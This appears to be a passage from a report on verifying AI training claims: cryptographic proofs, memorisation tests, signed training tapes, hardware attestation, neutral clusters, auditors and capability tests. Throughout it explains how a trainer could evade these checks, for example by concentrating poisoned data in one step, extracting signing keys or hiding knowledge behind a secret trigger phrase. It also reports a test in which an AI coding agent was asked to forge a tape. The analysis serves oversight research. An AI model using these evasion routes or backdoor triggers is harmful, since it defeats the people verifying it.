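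A small additional check can catch such a switch. AdamW normally moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step, for example 0.0001, while a switch changes most weights by much more. If the trainer had to open ten random weights before and after every step, the proofs would take roughly an hour on one GPU at the speed the design assumes. The verifier would have to pick the weights after the trainer had published both roots and while the trainer still had the values. A trainer could still move gradually from one model to the other, but this would take many false steps, and random checks would probably find one.

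### Looking for traces of the data in the model

Without zero-knowledge proofs, a verifier can check saved copies of the weights for signs that the model was trained on the declared documents. Choi and colleagues proposed this in 2023 as part of what they call proof-of-training-data. The trainer gives a trusted verifier the training data, the code and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals during the run. The verifier recomputes the seed, tests the saved copies, and retrains suspicious stretches of the run.

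The tests use the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. For a document d and weights W, memorisation is

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen documents − loss on d

If the average loss on unseen documents is 3.20 and the loss on d is 3.05, M is 0.15. In the experiments, average memorisation peaked in the first copy saved after the model had trained on the documents, then slowly faded. If this peak is missing, the trainer probably did not use the documents at the point in training it claimed. When the verifier tests 1 per cent of the documents, the seed check and these tests take about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the training itself, not counting retraining.

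Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights for 18,000 steps and saved a copy every 1,000 steps. They also found the memorisation effect in published copies of models with up to one billion weights. The effect grew stronger with model size but seemed weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

The tests worked well for omitted data. When the trainer skipped 5, 50 or 95 per cent of the documents between two saved copies of the model, the test results consistently differed from those for honest training.

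The memorisation test did not detect undeclared data, because the verifier cannot test documents it does not know about. In one test, Choi and colleagues added 50 per cent more text of the same kind to one stretch of the run. In another, they added 5 per cent more data in the form of program code. In both cases the weights moved unusually far between the two saved copies, and retraining that stretch on the declared data gave clearly different weights. But even the smaller addition came to about 25 million tokens. They say their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few places, so it cannot find planted backdoors or a few copyrighted books.

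It also does not cover reinforcement learning. The verifier needs hardware that can repeat parts of the run, and the trainer has to reveal everything to the verifier. The paper describes its tests as heuristics without a proof of security.

### Training Witnesses

A newer system moves the repeated steps to the trainer's own machines. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, developed it mainly to let machine-learning researchers check one another's results. A small protected program runs next to the training code and writes a signed record, called a tape. For every training step, it

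1. records a short summary of the weights, a hash of the optimiser's running averages and a hash of the batch;
2. records a summary of the new weights and a hash of the new averages after the update;
3. derives a random number from these entries and a secret, and uses it to decide whether to replay the step;
4. for a replay, restores the earlier state, runs the declared update again and compares the results.

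In the experiments, the program replayed 1 per cent of the steps. As with the audit seed, the trainer learns too late which steps the program will replay, so it cannot limit its cheating to the others. It also cannot keep restarting until it gets a favourable choice of steps, because the verifier counts an abandoned run as a failure.

The summary of the weights, called a sketch, has to be quick to compute at every step. The program multiplies each row of a weight matrix by a fixed matrix Q with fewer columns than the row has weights. Suppose a row contains the weights 1, 2 and 3, and Q has the single column 0.6, 0.64 and 0.48. The sketch of this row is

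1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.48 = 3.32

If the trainer changes only the first weight to 1.5, the sketch becomes 3.62. To keep it at 3.32, the trainer has to change at least one other weight. If Q has l columns, any change that preserves a row's sketch must affect at least l + 1 weights, so a verifier can find it more easily by comparing individual weights. The sketch after one step must also equal the sketch before the next, so the trainer cannot insert an unrecorded step between them.

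In each replay, the program also compares the optimiser's averages in full. Undeclared documents change the gradient and therefore the averages, so a replay of the affected step exposes them. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker for direct edits to the weights. If a model has two billion weights and the sketch keeps 100 numbers per row, the theorem guarantees only about a one-in-two-billion chance of detecting the smallest possible hidden edit. The sketch did better in practical tests. Liu and Sharma tried to change how a model with 100 million weights responded to chosen texts without altering its sketch, and the sketch detected every attempt they reported.

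A verifier can also use the tape to check whether a particular text, such as an exam question, was in the training data. The tape contains a short hash of every sequence of L consecutive tokens in that data. The verifier hashes the exam question in the same way and searches the tape for the results. If the hashes appear, the question was almost certainly in the data. Otherwise, the declared data did not contain it word for word, but could still have contained a paraphrase.

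As the paper defines them, however, these hashes would reveal the training data. The hash of tokens x₁ to x_L is x₁·a^(L−1) + x₂·a^(L−2) + … + x_L modulo a large prime p. Two neighbouring sequences share all but one token each. Multiplying the first hash by a and subtracting the result from the second cancels the shared tokens and leaves

x_(L+1) − a^L · x₁ (modulo p)

A computer can try all of the roughly 100,000 possible values of x₁. If p is large enough, only one will give a valid token for x_(L+1), so anyone with the tape and the public values of a and p could recover the text. A trainer with confidential data would need a different kind of hash.

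Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, which they split across two GPUs, training took up to 19 per cent longer and used up to 11 per cent more memory. The system detected added, replaced and omitted text almost every time at the levels of tampering that earlier research had found effective for poisoning a model. But the researchers had spread the tampering evenly over the run. If the system replays 1 per cent of the steps, a trainer has to falsify 459 steps before the chance of detection reaches 99 per cent. A trainer that put 250 poisoned documents into a single step would escape detection 99 times out of 100.

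To check a released model, the verifier computes the sketch of its weights, searches the tape for that sketch, and compares a hash of all the weights. This reveals later fine-tuning or a substituted model, but only if the verifier has the weights. The system cannot certify anything about models that users can reach only over the internet.

It also cannot detect earlier training in the starting weights. The verifier receives these weights in full, and Liu and Sharma assume it would notice anything suspicious. This is reasonable for a run that starts from a random seed, because the verifier can generate the same weights itself. For fine-tuning, it would have to judge billions of trained weights by inspection.

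The tape's reliability depends on the protected program, which runs on a computer the trainer controls. In theory, a zero-knowledge virtual machine could prove that the program ran correctly. To save time, the working version hides its keys in deliberately obscure code, and the researchers assume that the trainer can neither copy nor alter that code. Anyone who extracted the keys could sign a tape for a run that never happened. The program has had no full professional security audit. In a small test, Liu and Sharma asked an AI coding agent running the model Kimi K3 to forge a tape, and it had not succeeded after eight hours, but a company with a $100 million model to protect could try for much longer.

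## What can hardware, auditors and tests of the model show instead?

Some processors have a protected mode in which they can sign a statement about which program they ran on which data. A verifier who trusts the chip needs no zero-knowledge proof, and the trainer can keep using ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Liu and Sharma also rely on signed records of training, but they hide the signing keys in obscure code rather than in a processor's hardware.

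### Hardware attestation

In protected mode, a program gets its own area of memory, which even the machine's owner cannot alter while the program runs. When the program starts, the chip hashes the code and signs the hash with a secret key. The manufacturer confirms that the key belongs to one of its chips.

On its own, this signature shows only which program started. The right training program could still read the wrong dataset. Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2026), in *ExclaveFL*, therefore have the chip sign a new record after every piece of work, with hashes of the program, its inputs and its outputs. For the biology claim, the developer in the running example would need two such records:

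| Program | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Filter F | Raw corpus | Filtered dataset with root R |
| Training program | Filtered dataset with root R, specification, starting weights | Final weights |

The verifier checks both signatures and confirms that the training program read the dataset that F produced. If the developer had trained on the unfiltered corpus, the second record would contain a different root. The verifier receives only hashes, so the documents stay private, but someone the verifier trusts has to read the program's code to know what the program's hash represents.

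Guo and colleagues built their system for federated learning, in which several organisations, such as hospitals, train a shared model without exchanging their data. In the largest test, four participants with one H100 GPU each trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. The run took 11,897 seconds, 11 per cent longer than the 10,721 seconds it took without protection. Signing a record took about 4 milliseconds, and hashing a gigabyte of data took 0.7 seconds.

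One of the attested programs was a data filter. Each participant used a classifier with 38 million weights to remove toxic passages from its share of the text, about 25 million tokens. Filtering took 257 seconds and added about 2 per cent to the training time. The whole-number transformer in the section on filters is about three times as large, and proving its verdicts on the same amount of text would take roughly nine days on one GPU. At the measured speed and $2 per GPU-hour, running the attested classifier on the developer's one billion documents would cost about $3,000, compared with $8.7 million to prove the transformer's verdicts on them.

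These savings are useful only if the chip keeps its secrets. Attackers have repeatedly extracted data from protected memory through side channels, such as small differences in timing. An attacker who extracts a key that the verifier trusts can sign false records. ExclaveFL is designed to have only one secret, the signing key, and to keep it in a separate security processor. AMD, whose chips the researchers used, would have to change its firmware to support this. The tested version used a software substitute on the main processor, which leaves some risk of leaks.

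Guo and colleagues also assume that nobody physically extracts the key from the security processor. This assumption may be reasonable for a hospital, but not for a government that owns the machines. Shavit (2023) writes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its attestation. He expects inspectors could often detect such an attack afterwards, because most of them damage the chip.

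The verifier must also trust the manufacturer. A chip maker, or a government able to compel it, could vouch for a key that belongs to no real chip and use it to sign records of a run that never happened. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this a liability for international agreements, because only a handful of companies control chip designs.

Even a genuine record shows only that a chip ran the program at least once. The trainer could have run it many times and picked the result it liked best, or trained a copy of the model further on unprotected machines.

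Older GPUs have no protected mode. For differentially private training on these GPUs, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes splitting the work. A protected CPU holds the model, generates the noise and updates the weights, while an unprotected GPU computes the gradients. The CPU then recomputes a random sample of the GPU's results, so the method has the same weakness as other spot checks.

Guo and colleagues used four GPUs. Training a leading model takes thousands, and attesting the whole training run would require the protected mode on all of them. A trainer could start by attesting only the filter, which needs far fewer machines, and prove the training steps cryptographically. The dataset root would appear in both the attestation and the proof, linking them. Akgül and colleagues also see attestation as a complement to cryptographic proofs where those would require too much computation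 or leave gaps.

### A cluster that both sides trust

If the verifier distrusts the trainer's machines, the two sides can agree on others. Shavit proposes a neutral cluster, a small group of chips with no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. During training, the trainer keeps a transcript, which consists of the code and settings, the data in the order of use, and copies of the weights saved at intervals. The check then works as follows:

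1. The trainer gives the verifier hashes of everything in the transcript.
2. The verifier picks some stretches of the run and a random sample of the training documents.
3. The trainer loads the matching files into the cluster, which compares them with the hashes.
4. The cluster repeats the chosen stretches of training and checks that it arrives at nearly the same weights.
5. The cluster runs the agreed tests on the sampled documents and reports only whether the trainer passed.

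In the last step, the cluster could use a far larger filter than a zero-knowledge proof can handle, because it runs the filter as ordinary software. A classifier with 405 billion weights needs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP for a 512-token document, or about one second on an H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed. At $2 per GPU-hour, classifying 100,000 sampled documents would cost about $58, and classifying all one billion would cost about $580,000. The filter could therefore be as capable as the model, which should make it much harder to fool with rewritten documents.

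The verifier could also load a filter that the trainer has never seen. Shavit points out that the trainer has to commit to its transcript without knowing how the verifier will test it, and that nuclear inspectors keep some of their methods secret for the same reason.

Repeating the training is the less reliable part of the check. Small hardware differences make two repetitions produce different weights, so the cluster has to accept any weights within a certain distance of the saved ones. Shavit leaves a provably secure test as an open problem, and the memorisation tests that Choi and colleagues published later the same year did not solve it.

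Both sides must trust the cluster, because the verifier relies on it to compute correctly and the trainer has to load its weights and documents in readable form. A third party could run it, or the two sides could guard it together. They might need a separate cluster for each type of training chip, because a different chip may not reproduce the results closely enough. With more training, the trainer has to store more transcripts and the cluster, which repeats part of each run, has to do more computation. Shavit expects trainers to accept an overhead of 1 per cent much more readily than one of 20 per cent.

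A neutral cluster can check only the transcripts it receives. To find undeclared runs, Shavit would have AI chips occasionally save a hash of the weights in their memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the trainer would have to produce a transcript that accounts for each saved hash. If a company owned 100,000 H100s and each saved a hash every ten days on average, inspecting about 770 chips a year would give a 90 per cent chance of detecting a run of 10^25 FLOP within a month of its end.

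Shavit estimates that about 230 inspectors could do the work in a world with ten million faster chips, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But the saved hashes are only as reliable as the chips' firmware, so the verifier again depends on the manufacturer. Many chips sold before his proposal also lack the necessary security features. Because the inspectors check so few chips, they would usually miss 500 extra steps of fine-tuning on biology texts.

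### What cloud providers can infer

Many developers rent their GPUs from cloud providers, which keep records of how the machines are used. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) examined what providers can learn from data they mostly collect already for billing and maintenance.

A cloud provider's bill shows how many GPUs a customer rented and for how long, which sets an upper limit on the customer's computation. Suppose a developer rented 500 GPUs for 90 days. Even if each had run at 10^15 FLOP per second the whole time, the total would be 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold of 10^25. The bill covers only one provider, so a developer could exceed the threshold by spreading a run over several.

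It is harder to tell what kind of work the GPUs did. Large training runs keep thousands of chips steadily busy and produce regular traffic between them, with little traffic to the internet. In research that Heim and colleagues cite, a classifier was 95 per cent accurate at distinguishing AI workloads with ten different model architectures. They warn that results could be worse in commercial data centres, and that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when a mistake could trigger a report to a regulator. Customers can also disguise their work, although this usually slows it down.

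None of this data shows what text a model was trained on. To find out, a provider would have to look at the customer's files, which Heim and colleagues call unacceptable. They suggest that customers instead use protected processors to prove such details.

For a training proof, the provider's records would be most useful for checking that the run record is complete. If the run record accounts for 60 days of computing but the provider billed for 90, the verifier can ask about the other 30. This check costs almost nothing, but the verifier has to trust the provider. The records provide little independent evidence if the trainer owns its data centres or has close business ties to the provider, as several leading AI companies do.

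### Auditors who read the data

An auditor who reads some of the training documents can notice problems that no filter was built to find. A biologist who knows Finnish would recognise a Finnish laboratory protocol that an English keyword list misses. Auditors may also find patients' names, or pages of gibberish that suggest a planted backdoor, and decide to search for more. This requires no zero-knowledge proof, because the trainer reveals randomly drawn documents to the auditor and shows that they are included under the dataset root.

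Reading a random sample works well for common problems. If 1 per cent of the documents contain patient records, an auditor who reads 300 has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But if only 24,000 of a billion documents are hazardous, the auditor would have to read 125,000 for the same chance of finding one, which would take over 10,000 hours at five minutes each. An auditor could save time by reading documents that F scored just below its threshold, where many of F's mistakes probably are, but documents that somebody has rewritten to fool F may score much lower.

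Even 300 documents can reveal which sources the trainer uses, in roughly what proportions, and how it cleans them. They may also contain personal data, or text that the trainer promised a supplier it would keep confidential. An auditor who reads the documents in a guarded room without a network connection cannot copy them but can still remember them. A domestic regulator can punish an auditor who passes on secrets, while an inspector from a rival state might be expected to report everything. The public has to trust the auditor's competence and honesty because it cannot see the sample.

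### Tests of the finished model

A government worried about pathogens may care more about what the model can do than about its training data. Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT protocol, introduced in an earlier section, lets a trainer prove how a secret model scores on a test.

The auditor fixes the type of score and the range of acceptable results in advance, but chooses the test texts only after the trainer has committed to the weights, so the trainer cannot prepare the model for those texts. The proof hides the weights but not the architecture.

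For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, the benchmarks for proving the main operations add up to 41 to 59 seconds on one A100 GPU. Committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds, but the trainer does this only once per model. The auditor can check a proof in under half a second. At these speeds, proving the main operations for a test of 1,000 questions with up to 512 tokens each would take 11 to 16 hours and cost less than $35 at $2 per GPU-hour.

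The score can also measure how well the model predicts a single text. If the model predicts a newspaper's article far better than similar articles, it was probably trained on that article. A poor prediction does not show that the article was absent from the training data, because models memorize only some of that data.

A test of hazardous knowledge can expose problems that a proof about filtered data would miss. It can detect knowledge of a toxin whether the model learned it from a document that F overlooked, from the earlier training that produced its starting weights, or from undeclared fine-tuning before the commitment. The verifier must still check that the committed model is the one in use.

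A low hazard score does not prove that the trainer filtered its data. A small or barely trained model scores close to chance even if its data was full of laboratory protocols. A trainer can also leave the protocols in and later train the model to answer questions about them badly. The knowledge may remain in the weights and resurface after a little fine-tuning. Or the trainer may have taught the model to answer correctly only when a prompt contains a secret phrase that the auditor doesn't know.

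The reverse inference fails too, since the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues still beat guessing on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology.

A verifier could test whether knowledge is missing or suppressed by fine-tuning the model on hazardous papers, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and measuring how quickly its score rises. This test requires access to the weights, perhaps on a neutral cluster. zkLLMPoT doesn't cover the test because it proves only a single pass through the model.

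Liang and colleagues warn against treating their certificate as a general guarantee of a model's safety or origin. The auditor also needs fresh questions for every test, since the trainer sees the old ones and could train its next model on them.

### Combining methods

Because each method has gaps, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose using several at once. Their working paper, based on existing research and 18 expert interviews, concerns projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. It describes six largely independent kinds of evidence:

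| Method | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips' records of their own work | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data exchanged between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Sensors such as power meters | Whether the declared work adds up to the expected total | Unsolved technical problems, and probably a need for neutral clusters |
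| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | People may lie without being caught |
| National intelligence | Spying, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues argue that each method, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, so a violator would have to defeat all of them. If three methods each miss a violation one time in five, and they fail independently, all three miss it less than one time in a hundred. But if two of them rely on chips from the same manufacturer, one hidden flaw could disable both.

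Staff may be the best source of evidence for claims about data. A power meter gives the same reading for filtered and unfiltered text, while the engineers who prepared the dataset know whether they ran the filter. Methods that rely on staff also need little new technology. Baker and colleagues expect violators to be able to get around the technical methods until research has made substantial progress.

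### The dispute over zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs are not among the six methods. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker and colleagues considered them promising in principle but impractical for the largest models. They reportedly estimated that such proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, turning a $100 million run into a $50 trillion one. They also reportedly thought the trainer would have to reveal the model's architecture. Shavit had also concluded in 2023 that the technique was too inefficient for long training runs on models with billions of weights.

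Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept these objections to existing systems, but not to zero-knowledge proofs in general. Existing systems prove an entire calculation in whole-number arithmetic. Their June 2026 design would instead prove random samples of what the GPUs actually computed and keep the architecture in a secret specification, at an estimated overhead of 2 to 10 per cent. They also argue that chips made for verification would take six to ten years to arrive, compared with about 36 months for their own proof of concept.

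The two cost estimates are not directly comparable, because much of the June 2026 design's saving comes from checking only a sample, which a neutral cluster can also do. The cluster also needs no proof that imitates floating-point arithmetic. The June 2026 design's advantage is confidentiality, since the trainer never has to load its weights and documents into a machine that someone else helps control.

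The comparison of timetables also favours the design, because its 36 months lead only to a proof of concept, whereas the six to ten years include installing new chips across whole clusters. Processors with a protected mode are already on sale, and Guo and colleagues used them for their tests. A regulator who trusts the manufacturer could start with these processors. A rival state probably would not accept them, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have such states in mind. But their design also needs network taps or signed network cards, so a rival state would have to be confident that nobody had tampered with those devices.
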